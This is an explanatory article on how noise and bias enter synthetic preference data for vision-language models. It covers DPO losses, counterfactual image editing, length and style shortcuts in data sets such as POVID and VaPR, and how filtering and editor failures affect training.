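# Noise and bias in synthetic preference data for vision-language models, and what filtering does about them

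## What is synthetic preference data, and how is it made?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe photographs, read charts or check scanned forms. Developers usually build one by connecting two existing models. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of numerical vectors, and a large language model generates text. A small network between them converts the vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of a question.

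In a vision-language model, the language model has had far more training than its connection to the vision encoder. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* that the collections of paired images and text are several orders of magnitude smaller than the text corpora used to train the language model. As a result, the wording of a question can determine the answer. If a user asks for the tall animal with the longest neck in a picture of an elephant, a model may answer "giraffe". Researchers call such tendencies language priors.

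In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models an image of a peacock edited to have three legs, and the models often counted two. Qwen3-VL 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered questions about the relative positions of objects for 83.2% of images with common layouts, but for only 41.2% of images edited to have rare ones. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on edited images by 15.1 percentage points across five tasks. Evidently, the model could extract the correct information from many of the edited images, but patterns learned in training overrode it.

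Ordinary training does little to discourage a model from ignoring the image. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, falls as the model gives more probability to the correct answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average loss of the best model that ignores the image is higher than that of the best model that uses it by exactly $I(A;V \mid Q)$, the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ for someone who already knows the question $Q$. If "yellow" is the right answer to "What color is the banana?" for 99 of 100 training photos and "green" is right for the other, perfect use of the image lowers the average loss by only 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a question whose two answers are equally common.

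How much current models rely on the text depends heavily on the questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) withheld the images from six well-known benchmarks, and four frontier models of 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) had a model write new questions meant to require the image. Without the image, the accuracy of six smaller open models fell to between 1% and 9%.

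One remedy is to train on preference pairs. Each pair holds two examples for the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and the contrast can target a specific mistake the developer wants to remove. Collecting such pairs from people is slow and expensive, and few public collections include images. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), which describes an open model for European Portuguese, gives that shortage as the reason for generating preference labels automatically. Synthetic preference data are pairs whose content or labels come from models. They are cheap, but models often check them as well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that scoring or filtering with language models introduces biases of its own.

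### How a model learns from a pair

Most work on such pairs uses direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it to replace a longer procedure, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then tune the language model against it by reinforcement learning. With an image in the prompt, the loss for one pair is

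$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m, q)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the logarithms are natural. The expression inside the large brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the trained model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. The constant $\beta$ scales the margin. A larger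 $\beta$ makes the loss level off after a smaller change in the probabilities, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

For example, a photo might show a red cup beside a laptop, with the question "What is beside the laptop?" The chosen answer is "a red cup" and the rejected answer is "a bowl". If the reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and training changes them to 0.4 and 0.2, the ratios of new to reference probability are 2 and 0.5. Their logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693, which differ by 1.386. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.139 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.139) = 0.626$. Training has lowered the loss from 0.693, its value before the first step, when both ratios were 1 and the margin was 0.

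The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If training had instead cut the probability of the chosen answer from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.05, the margin and the loss would be the same, although the correct answer had become less likely. The weight of each pair also changes during training. It equals $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.465 in the example. The pairs that the model still orders against their labels therefore get the largest weights, including any pair whose label is reversed.

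Nothing in this loss forces the model to look at the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained the three-billion-parameter model Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of invented content in answers. The team therefore added a second loss, which keeps the answer fixed and compares two images:

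$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

The image $m_w$ fits the answer, and $m_l$ fits it less well or contradicts it. In the example, $m_w$ is the photo with the red cup, and $m_l$ is a copy with the cup replaced by a bowl. Suppose the reference model gives "a red cup" a probability of 0.2 for both photos, and training changes this to 0.3 for $m_w$ and 0.1 for $m_l$. The margin is then 0.1 × log 3, or 0.110, and the loss is 0.640. A model that still ignored the image would give the answer the same probability for both photos, so its margin would stay at zero and its loss at 0.693, whatever it had learned about the wording.

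Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that the image-side loss looks like DPO but does not follow from the same derivation. DPO's formula for an answer's reward contains a normalizing term that depends on the image and the question. This term cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. The image-side loss pairs two different images, whose terms differ, but drops the terms anyway. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each image its own correct answer and comparing the two answers under each image in turn. Luo and colleagues defend the image-side loss in their method, Image-DPO, with a proof that the loss bounds the usual reinforcement-learning objective from above.

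### Four ways to make a pair

A developer can ask the model the same question several times and have a second model, the judge, rank the answers. *RLAIF-V* (2024) does this and samples all candidates under the same conditions, so that they are less likely to differ in ways other than trustworthiness. The answers resemble what the model would produce anyway, which helps training. However, Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, argue that language priors may drive all the samples, leaving the judge to pick the least bad guess. Before sampling, they extract a list of objects that the image supports and add it to the prompt.

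**Inserting an error.** A language model starts with a good answer and adds errors to it. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) uses GPT-4V to add plausible but false details to correct answers, and the altered versions become the rejected ones. The developer knows what is wrong in each pair, or at least what error the language model was meant to introduce. Nam and Jeong object that this outside intervention makes the text unlike anything the model in training would say. Liu and colleagues rewrite both the chosen and the rejected answer. One model captions the image, another sorts the claims in sampled answers by whether they agree with the caption, and a language model writes a good answer from the claims that agree and a bad one from those that don't. A mistake in the caption can therefore end up in the chosen answer.

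**Masking or corrupting the input.** A developer can also get the model to produce the bad answer by withholding information it needs. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) masks either all the visual information, so that the model answers from language alone, or all the text, so that it answers from the image alone. Training then treats this answer as the rejected one and the correct answer as the preferred one. The model sometimes guesses right despite the masking, so the rejected answer isn't always bad. Damaged images can also serve directly as $m_l$ in the image-side loss. *CHiP* (2025) reports the best results at an intermediate level of added noise. The suggested reason is that light noise leaves it unclear why one image should be preferred, while heavy noise makes the choice too easy to teach the model anything.

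**Editing the image.** In the last route, an image-generation model creates a counterfactual image by changing one fact in the picture, so that the old answer becomes false and a new one becomes true. The two images can be used for both losses because each has its own correct answer. They also target the habit described above, since the question stays the same while the answer changes. This route uses more models in sequence than the others.

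### A red cup becomes a bowl

The table shows what each step of the procedure should produce for the photo of the laptop and the red cup, and one way the step can fail.

| Step | Intended result | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | "Replace the cup with a bowl" | The language model overlooks a second red cup on the other side of the laptop |
| Edit | The same photo with a bowl in the cup's place | The editor leaves the cup's handle on the bowl, or repaints the laptop too |
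| Question | "What is beside the laptop?" | The wording gives the answer away, as in "What is the soup in?" |
| Two answers | For the edited photo, "a bowl" chosen and "a red cup" rejected | The language model writes the answers from the proposal, without checking what the editor produced |
| Filter | The pair stays only if the old answer is now false | The judge passes a failed edit or throws out a good one |

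Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, built a data set in nearly this way, but used it for distillation rather than DPO. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's word probabilities. They started with 5,079 existing multiple-choice questions and asked a vision-language model to find a wrong option that one local edit could make true, or to return nothing if none qualified. The editing took about 17 hours and cost roughly 643 yuan, or 0.13 yuan per attempt. It succeeded in 4,396 cases, and a second check by a vision-language model left 2,959 pairs, 58.3% of the starting number.

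According to Sun and colleagues, that second check accepts a pair only if the answer flips. But the prompt they print for it is for judging how faithfully the editor carried out the editing instruction, and it includes the two images and the instruction but not the question or the answers. A photo with a second red cup could pass because the editor did as instructed, even though "a red cup" is still a correct answer.

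Other groups use different checks. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and little outside it, because current image editors can make unrequested changes. *SafetyPairs* (2025) checks each edited image with about five yes-or-no questions about facts that should have changed and facts that should not. Wang and colleagues at Princeton used two human annotators who did not know the intended answer. They accepted 510 of the 936 images edited with Google's Gemini, or 54.5%. That rate is close to the yield of Sun and colleagues, but the edits and standards differed, so the similarity is not evidence that the automatic check was accurate.

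### Noise and bias

Suppose a developer repeats the red-cup procedure on 10,000 photos of different objects. The editor fails to change a few hundred of them, so a pair might mark "a bowl" as the better answer for a photo that still shows a cup. If these failures are random across objects, scenes and answers, they are noise, meaning errors in individual pairs that follow no pattern a model could learn. Noise weakens what the model learns from the correct pairs but does not teach it a different pattern.

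Now suppose that every edit succeeds, but the language model proposes a bowl each time. The labels are all correct, yet "a bowl" is the chosen answer for every edited photo, so a model trained on those photos can widen its margin just by favoring the word "bowl". This is bias, a systematic pattern in the data that the developer did not intend to teach. The word "bowl" is a shortcut, a cue that separates chosen from rejected examples without the intended skill. The developer could remove this shortcut by adding the original photos with the two answers swapped. If the editor leaves a smooth patch wherever it paints, however, the patch would remain a usable cue after the swap, because it would still mark the photos in which the new answer is right.

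The same fault can produce noise or bias. An image editor that fails at random on one photo in twenty adds noise. If it fails mainly on glass objects, it adds bias, because a model trained on the data can learn the pattern.

What a filter can do about an error depends on whether the error is random or systematic. A judge that examines one pair at a time has a fair chance of catching the unchanged cup, because that pair is wrong on its own. Nothing in any single bowl pair justifies rejecting it, since each bowl is a correct answer to its question and the pattern appears only across the whole collection. Adding more data of the same kind helps with random failures, which tend to average out, but it repeats the pattern in the bowls.

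## What goes wrong when a language model writes the proposals and answers?

The problem in the bowl example was that a language model kept proposing the same object, even though every pair was correct. Text that language models write for synthetic pairs can have other problems too. A proposal can be implausible or repeat earlier ones. An answer meant to be wrong may be right, and a question may have several good answers. A rewrite that changes a fact in an answer can also change the answer's length or style.

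### Implausible and repetitive proposals

Researchers encountered the problem of implausible text before they began preference training on images. Around 2022, several groups built tests in which a model sees an image and must choose between its true caption and a false one. They made the false captions with simple rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words. This produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse," which anyone can reject without seeing the image.

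*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the weakness with two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. These models always picked the caption with the higher score, and they beat 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on nine of ten test tasks.

The same cue distorted training. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to reject false captions in which a rule had replaced one word. Its accuracy on new captions of that kind was 94.5%, against 77.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. They then had ChatGPT write the replacements, with instructions to keep each sentence fluent and sensible. On those captions the advantage shrank from 17.4 points to 3.5 (88.3% against 84.8%), because most of the apparent progress had come from spotting odd sentences.

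ChatGPT's captions were harder to spot, but some clues remained. Hsieh and colleagues therefore scored the true and false captions for plausibility and grammar with two text-only models, and discarded examples until score gaps of any given size favored the true caption as often as the false one. The models' accuracy then fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. This balancing removes only the cues that the two models measure. In 2,754 of the 7,512 remaining examples, ChatGPT had made the false caption by adding an object or attribute to the true one, so the false caption is probably longer in most of them. Always picking the shorter caption might still work well on those examples.

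Newer language models seldom write absurd statements such as "grass eats a horse", but when a developer asks one for a different color or number thousands of times, it tends to return the same few values. As with the bowls, a model trained on this data can learn to recognize the edited answer by those values.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* that trivially wrong rejected answers also destabilize training. In their account, such answers keep pushing the model's weights in unhelpful directions even when their loss is negligible.

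### Wrong answers that are right

A language model that sees only text cannot check whether the false statements it writes are actually false for the image. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of the caption "a man and a child sitting on a sofa". Replacing "child" with "girl" seems to introduce an error, but the new caption is true if the child is a girl. They had people compare the generated captions with the images and remove such cases. Using such a caption as the rejected answer in a preference pair would teach a model to avoid a correct answer. Masking the input carries a similar risk because the model sometimes guesses correctly.

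In other pairs, the rewrite changes something that the question did not ask about. In one published example from VaPR, a data set described below, the question is "What are the weather conditions in the image?" The chosen answer says that the weather is rainy and that people are holding umbrellas against the pouring rain. The rejected answer is the same except that it changes the pouring rain to a light drizzle, so someone who wanted to know the weather would accept either.

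Vague questions cause similar trouble. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, used GPT-5 to write a question for each pair of similar images, along with a chosen answer that fits the first image and a rejected answer that fits the second. Their checklist rules out questions that are vague or subjective, or that cover more than one difference. For instance, if a red cup has become a blue bowl, "What is beside the laptop, and what color is it?" mixes two facts, and a model could learn the color without learning to recognize the object. The checklist also forbids words such as "original" and "edited", and flags answers that are wrong for their image or don't match each other in style.

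### Changes in length and style

Suppose the correct answer to a question about a photo is "There are four planes visible in the image." A language model can make this false by changing "four" to "six". It might also write "Five planes can be seen in the image", which changes both the number and the sentence pattern. Or it might write that seven planes are visible in the sky and add that each is leaving a bright white trail, which makes the answer ten words longer. All three are wrong about the number, but the second and third can also be distinguished from the original by their form. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity and stock phrases among the surface cues that models can learn from preference pairs instead of quality.

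Inserting errors tends to add words. One example is POVID, the data set built this way in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell POVID's good answers from its bad ones without images. They built reward models, which score answers, from the open model InternVL2-8B. A version trained and tested with images ranked 100.0% of held-out POVID pairs correctly, and a version that never saw an image ranked 99.5% correctly.

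Two other collections gave similar results, but with lower accuracy. Without images, accuracy was 85.4% on VLFeedback, whose labels come from a model, and 85.5% on RLHF-V, whose corrections come from people. With images, it was 87.1% and 87.0%, respectively. Human-written corrections can evidently leave textual cues too, although those in POVID are much stronger.

Length explains only part of this. Li and colleagues found that the chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, so always picking the shorter answer would be right more often than not. When they balanced the test pairs for length, the text-only model's accuracy fell slightly but stayed high. In the individual cases they examined, the inserted errors were often descriptions that the question had not asked for. The reward models had learned to penalize unrequested description, whether or not it was true. In one case,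 slightly rewording both answers made the models, with or without the image, score the wrong one higher. A reward model trained on POVID with images scored as low as 47.8% on pairs from another collection, slightly worse than guessing.

Some developers have avoided inserted errors for this reason. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a large vision-language model, warns that reward models tend to learn the patterns that separate edited answers from originals. The model's developers mainly sampled several answers to each question and had other models grade them against the known correct answer.

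### Changing only the fact

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) also inserted errors, but tried to make each edit as small as possible. They started with correct answers from LLaVA-665K, a public training collection, and removed items poorly suited to such edits, such as multiple-choice questions and text-only exercises. They then used keywords to sort the rest into ten kinds of task, including color, counting, spatial relations and captions.

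GPT-4o wrote the rejected answers by editing the correct ones, which served as the chosen answers. For example, it changed "The room has hard wood floors" to "The room has carpeted floors". It received the question, the correct answer and instructions for that kind of task, but not the image, because the team reasoned that language models understand text more reliably than vision-language models understand images. More general instructions had often led to irrelevant changes, extra words or a new style. For captions, GPT-4o first listed the details in the text, such as an airplane's color and position, and then altered a random half to three quarters of them. The data set has 30,000 pairs and cost about $300 to generate.

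For colors, counts and captions, the team also kept a penalty list of the changes GPT-4o had recently used most, updating it after every ten samples. In one example, the correct answer describes a subway train as orange, blue and silver, and the penalty list includes black. GPT-4o may change the colors to pink, turquoise and white, but a version with black is rejected. GPT-4o then gets a second try, and if that fails too, the sample goes back into the pool for a later run. The paper gives the length of the list as two values in some places and ten in another.

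A penalty list counters the pattern in the bowl example, but it may make the edits implausible again. As common values drop out, the editor has to use rarer ones. In the published examples, black couches become orange and a mostly white living room becomes turquoise. A model could guess without looking at the image that the stranger color is the false one, and a comparison of length and wording would not reveal this cue.

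Three annotators, including some who wrote the paper, checked the content of each of 500 pairs drawn from all ten kinds of task. The team told them to ignore length and wording, which it measured separately. In 97% of the pairs, they judged that the rejected answer met the criteria, meaning that it was wrong in content and not just another version of the chosen one. Their agreement was 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the 97% rate holds for all 30,000 pairs, about 900 have a rejected answer that fails the criteria.

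Wadhawan and colleagues measured differences in wording by edit distance, the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. In the example of the planes, the distance from the correct answer is 1 for the version with only a new number, 5 for the one with a new sentence pattern and 11 for the one with added description. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The comparison covers four earlier data sets. A large closed model helped write HA-DPO and POVID, while RLAIF-V and CSR use answers that the models in training produced themselves.

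| Data set | Average edit distance (words) | Average length gap (tokens) | Pairs with the rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79% |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 59% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55% |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 62% |

Among answers of more than 100 tokens, the edit distance is still 19 for VaPR, against 53 to 97 for the others. This comparison is limited to long answers because they leave more room for changes, and CSR contains only long ones.

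Two sampled answers can differ in almost every word without the wording of either indicating which is better, so a large distance is not in itself a bias. A length bias depends on which answer tends to be longer as well as on the size of the difference. RLAIF-V is close to even, with the rejected answer longer in 55% of pairs. VaPR is the most lopsided of the five at 79%, but its rejected answers are only about one token longer on average. That 79% may also include pairs of equal length, because the shares don't count ties separately and swapping one color for another often leaves the length unchanged.

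The other 21% of VaPR pairs may matter more. In these, the chosen answer is ten tokens longer on average. A clearly longer answer is therefore probably the chosen one, and a model could learn that rule.

### How the pairs behave in training

Wadhawan and colleagues next trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, separately on three data sets with identical settings. The first was a 10,000-pair subset of VaPR, and the second was POVID's 17,000 public pairs. They created the third by applying a method called SIMA to the questions in the VaPR subset. In SIMA, the model answers each question twice, once by taking the most likely word at every step and once by sampling at random. The same model then judges which answer is better.

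Reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which the margin favors the chosen answer. During training, it reached almost 100% very early on POVID, but rose more slowly on VaPR and never got that high. Even before training, the reference model gave POVID's rejected answers much lower probabilities than the chosen ones, and this gap was wider than for VaPR.

Wadhawan and colleagues conclude that the model was probably separating POVID's answers by length and style. The curve alone cannot establish this, since obvious factual errors would also be easy to learn. The text-only test by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the model ranked 99.5% of the pairs correctly without images to check the facts against.

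Unlike POVID's pairs, whose main problem is bias, SIMA's suffer mainly from noise. Reward accuracy on SIMA stayed near 50%, which is chance level. About 20% of the pairs consisted of two identical answers, which provide no training signal under DPO because their margin is always zero. Many others were nearly identical, which gives the judge model little basis for choosing between them, so many of its labels are probably close to random.

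After training, the VaPR version did best on most of the ten benchmarks. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades, the original model scored 64.8. The score rose to 67.2 with POVID, 68.5 with SIMA and 74.4 with VaPR. The comparison with SIMA is cleaner because both used the same questions. POVID used different questions and images, so its lower score may not be due to the editing alone.

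Training on the full set of 30,000 pairs improved all six models, but the stronger ones gained less. The table shows the average relative gain over the ten benchmarks and the scores on two of them. CV-Bench tests counting, spatial relations and depth. NaturalBench combines two similar images with two questions whose answers differ between the images, so a model that ignores the image scores poorly.

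| Model | Average gain | CV-Bench, before and after | NaturalBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7% | 62.1, 62.9 | 12.7, 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 6% | 62.5, 64.6 | 14.9, 18.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 5% | 66.5, 69.0 | 24.3, 25.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 3% | 75.7, 76.3 | 30.8, 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2% | 71.5, 72.7 | 25.4, 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1% | 80.1, 81.1 | 32.0, 32.8 |

The average gain is 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Much of the LLaVA-1.5 gain comes from a few tests. LLaVA-1.5 7B gained 11.4 points on LLaVA-in-the-Wild but only 0.5 on SEED-Bench, a broad test of perception and reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained 0.1 points on each. All six models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and because the gains shrink from each family to the next, there is little reason to expect large gains from training the leading models on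 the same data.

The improvement came from the contrast between the answers. When the team replaced DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, average performance fell for all six models, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B dropped from 101.4 to 80.2 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild. This control does not isolate the effect of matching length and style. That would require rewriting the same answers both with and without the restrictions.

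The team repeated the editing with Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to make a second version of the data. The edits were somewhat looser, with an average edit distance of 10 instead of 6 and a length gap of 6 tokens instead of 3. Models trained on this version reached 99% of the performance of those trained on a comparable subset from GPT-4o, so differences of this size seem to matter little.

The open editor also sometimes changed only one of two details that depended on each other, such as a kitchen and its oven. A text-only model could notice the mismatch. The problem was worst in captions and abstract reasoning, and the team left both out of this version.

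Before training on VaPR, all three model families leaned toward "Yes" on NaturalBench's yes-or-no questions. Afterward they answered "No" more often than "Yes", especially LLaVA-1.5 13B. Each question has different answers for its two images, so a model with no leaning would say "Yes" and "No" about equally often. The training therefore seems to have replaced one bias with a milder one in the other direction, though Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception. The team had balanced the "Yes" and "No" answers in the training data, so an uneven number of them is unlikely to be the cause.

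### Describing what changed between two images

Counterfactual images, made by editing photos, also need a written description of what actually changed, so that the question and answers fit the edited image and not just the proposal. *EditCaption* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well vision-language models do this. Each model saw an image before and after an edit and wrote the instruction that would turn the first into the second.

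Human annotators checked model-written instructions for 400 image pairs for critical errors, which make an instruction unusable. Three open models made such errors in about half of the cases: 47.75% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 51.2% for GLM-4.5V and 51.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Size helped very little, since Qwen3-VL-235B has about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-32B. The rate was 42.25% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Gemini 3 Pro.

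Models most often failed in three ways. They confused directions, for example by writing that a person now holds a cup in the right hand when it was the left. They also misdescribed changes of viewpoint and left out details, such as the flower's color in "Add flower". Some instructions were ambiguous, such as "Delete person" for a photo of several people. The editor then has to choose whom to delete, and a later question about "the person" may have no single right answer.

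To reduce these errors, Wang and colleagues first trained the two Qwen3-VL models on 100,000 instructions that people had refined. They then built 10,000 preference pairs, using a faulty instruction from the trained model as the rejected example and a human correction as the chosen one. They trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that demands a larger margin for more serious errors. Critical errors fell to 17.5% for the larger model and 23.75% for the smaller. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reduced them to 23% and 29%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new training method.

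The larger model's instructions were then fully correct in 70.25% of cases, up from 41.75%. Wang and colleagues consider that too unreliable for building large data sets without supervision. But their test images came from an in-house collection chosen to include difficult spatial changes, so error rates may be lower for a simple swap, such as a cup for a bowl.

Flawed instructions were still useful for training an image editor. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the open editor Step1X-Edit on a million image pairs, once with instructions from the original Qwen3-VL-235B and once with instructions from their improved model. The editor's score on the ImgEdit benchmark rose from 3.06 to 3.36 with the original model's instructions and to 3.88 with the improved model's.

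## What goes wrong when images are edited to make the pairs?

An image editor given the instruction "Replace the red cup with a bowl" may leave the cup in place, change the laptop too, or leave a patch that shows the photo was edited. It also has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out. This instruction doesn't specify the bowl's color or contents, so the editor may draw the same white bowl of cereal every time.

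The likely faults depend partly on the kind of editor. Most editors are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps, guided by text. An instruction-based editor such as InstructPix2Pix also uses the original photo as a guide, but it generates the whole picture anew. It has to redraw the laptop along with the bowl, and nothing guarantees an exact copy. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attributes many unrequested changes to this design, because every step works on the entire image.

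The alternative is to repaint one region, a technique called inpainting. A detector marks the area of the cup, and the diffusion model fills in only that area, so the laptop stays as it was. If the marked area misses the cup's shadow, the shadow stays too. A seam may also show where new pixels meet old ones.

### How often do edits fail?

Mao and colleagues built an editor called VAREdit, which predicts the edited image at increasing levels of detail instead of removing noise. To compare it with other editors, they had GPT-4o give each edit two scores from 0 to 10, one for following the instruction and one for leaving the rest of the image alone. The table shows average scores on EMU-Edit, a set of 3,589 test edits. Balance is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low.

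| Editor | Instruction followed | Rest preserved | Balance | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 3.36 | 6.30 | 2.92 | 3.5 |
| UltraEdit | 4.88 | 7.70 | 4.54 | 2.6 |
| OmniGen | 4.74 | 8.71 | 4.67 | 16.5 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 7.42 | 8.80 | 7.21 | 28.5 |
| VAREdit (8B) | 8.28 | 8.46 | 7.89 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 9.11 | 8.60 | 8.55 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o-Image | 9.52 | 9.05 | 9.14 | not given |

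An editor can get a perfect preservation score by returning the original photo, which helps explain OmniGen's results. For InstructPix2Pix, the harmonic mean of the two average scores would be 4.38, well above the reported 2.92. The reported figure therefore seems to be an average over individual edits, and the gap means that many edits scored well on one measure and badly on the other. For GPT-4o-Image, the two figures are close, at 9.28 and 9.14. Its lead may be partly due to the judge, GPT-4o, which was scoring images from a model in its own family.

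Removing an object seems to be harder than replacing one. On another test, ImgEdit-Bench, all five editors that Mao and colleagues compared scored lower on removal than on replacement. GPT-4o-Image scored 3.81 on removal and 4.49 on replacement, while the older UltraEdit scored 1.71 and 3.13. A developer who wants pairs about whether an object is present should therefore expect more failed edits than one who only swaps objects.

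Speed also affects which editor a developer can use. At the speeds in the table, making 100,000 edits one after another would take about 77 days with Qwen-Image-Edit and 33 hours with VAREdit.

These scores measure the quality of the edits but don't show how many were usable. Sun and colleagues report that Qwen-Image-3.0, a newer editor, succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 cases (86.6%), but it is doubtful that all of these edits were correct. In the main text, they say that the images passed "image-edit validation" but not what the validation tested. The appendix lists the count next to the running time and price, and where a reader would expect a validation prompt, it repeats the instructions for the planner, the model that proposes the edits. The count may just be the number of images the editing service returned.

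The 683 missing cases are equally unclear. Since the planner could decline a question, some of them may never have reached the editor.

The next check rejected 1,437 of these images, almost a third, which suggests that many were faulty. The procedure sends rejected pairs back to the planner for a new instruction, so the final yield of 58.3% is not the success rate for first attempts.

Failed edits also get into image editors' training data. To train VAREdit, Mao and colleagues combined two public collections, SEED-Data-Edit and ImgEdit, into a set of 3.92 million pairs. They first used a vision-language model to screen the SEED-Data-Edit pairs and removed those in which the edited image did not follow the instruction well. Without such filtering, some training examples could teach the editor to ignore instructions.

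### Image-DPO: one model proposes, asks and grades

Image-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, relies on the model being trained for almost every decision. The model, for instance LLaVA-1.5-7B, takes an existing photo and proposes several changes. For each change, it picks a tool. Stable Diffusion XL generates a new image from a description, InstructPix2Pix edits the photo by instruction, and Grounded-SAM finds one object and replaces it. For Grounded-SAM, the model also names the object to remove and its replacement. It then writes questions and answers based on the new image and the instruction that produced it. Finally, it rates its own answers.

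This arrangement needs neither human labels nor a stronger model, but one mistake can pass through every step. In one published example, the model generates an instruction to add a headset to a photo of a chef. If the editing tool had failed to add it, the model might still have generated a question about the headset, based on its own instruction. A model that fails to detect the missing headset when it generates the question may well fail again when it rates the answer.

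In the published example, the chef does wear a headset. The question is what significance it has for his work, and the answer is that he probably uses it to talk to the kitchen staff. Another question is about the purpose of a motorcycle's kickstand, and the answer is that it keeps the parked motorcycle upright. Both questions can be answered without seeing the photos. The prompt's instruction to write "insightful" and "thought-provoking" questions may partly explain this. The team picked the examples at random, so such questions are probably common in the data.

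In the next stage, Luo and colleagues keep the question and answer the same but make the new images worse by blurring them or turning them into coarse blocks of pixels. For images made with Grounded-SAM, they also use a change to a single object as the contrast, if it covers more than 10% of the picture. In the image-side loss, the better image is $m_w$ and the worse one is $m_l$. They trained the LLaVA models on 800,000 such pairs.

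This teaches the model little when the question is about the kickstand. A kickstand keeps a motorcycle upright whether or not the photo is sharp, but the loss lowers the probability of that answer for the blurred photo relative to the sharp one. Lowering the probability would make sense for a question about the motorcycle's color.

Luo and colleagues tested the result on ViLP, their own benchmark of 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the answer the wording suggests, and the other two contradict it, like the elephant in the question about the longest neck. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 600 contradicting images, with and without a preceding sentence that hints at the wrong answer.

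| Training | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.67% | 37.67% |
| Text-DPO | 31.34% | 37.83% |
| Text-DPO with damaged images | 31.0% | 37.5% |
| Image-DPO | 34.17% | 39.33% |

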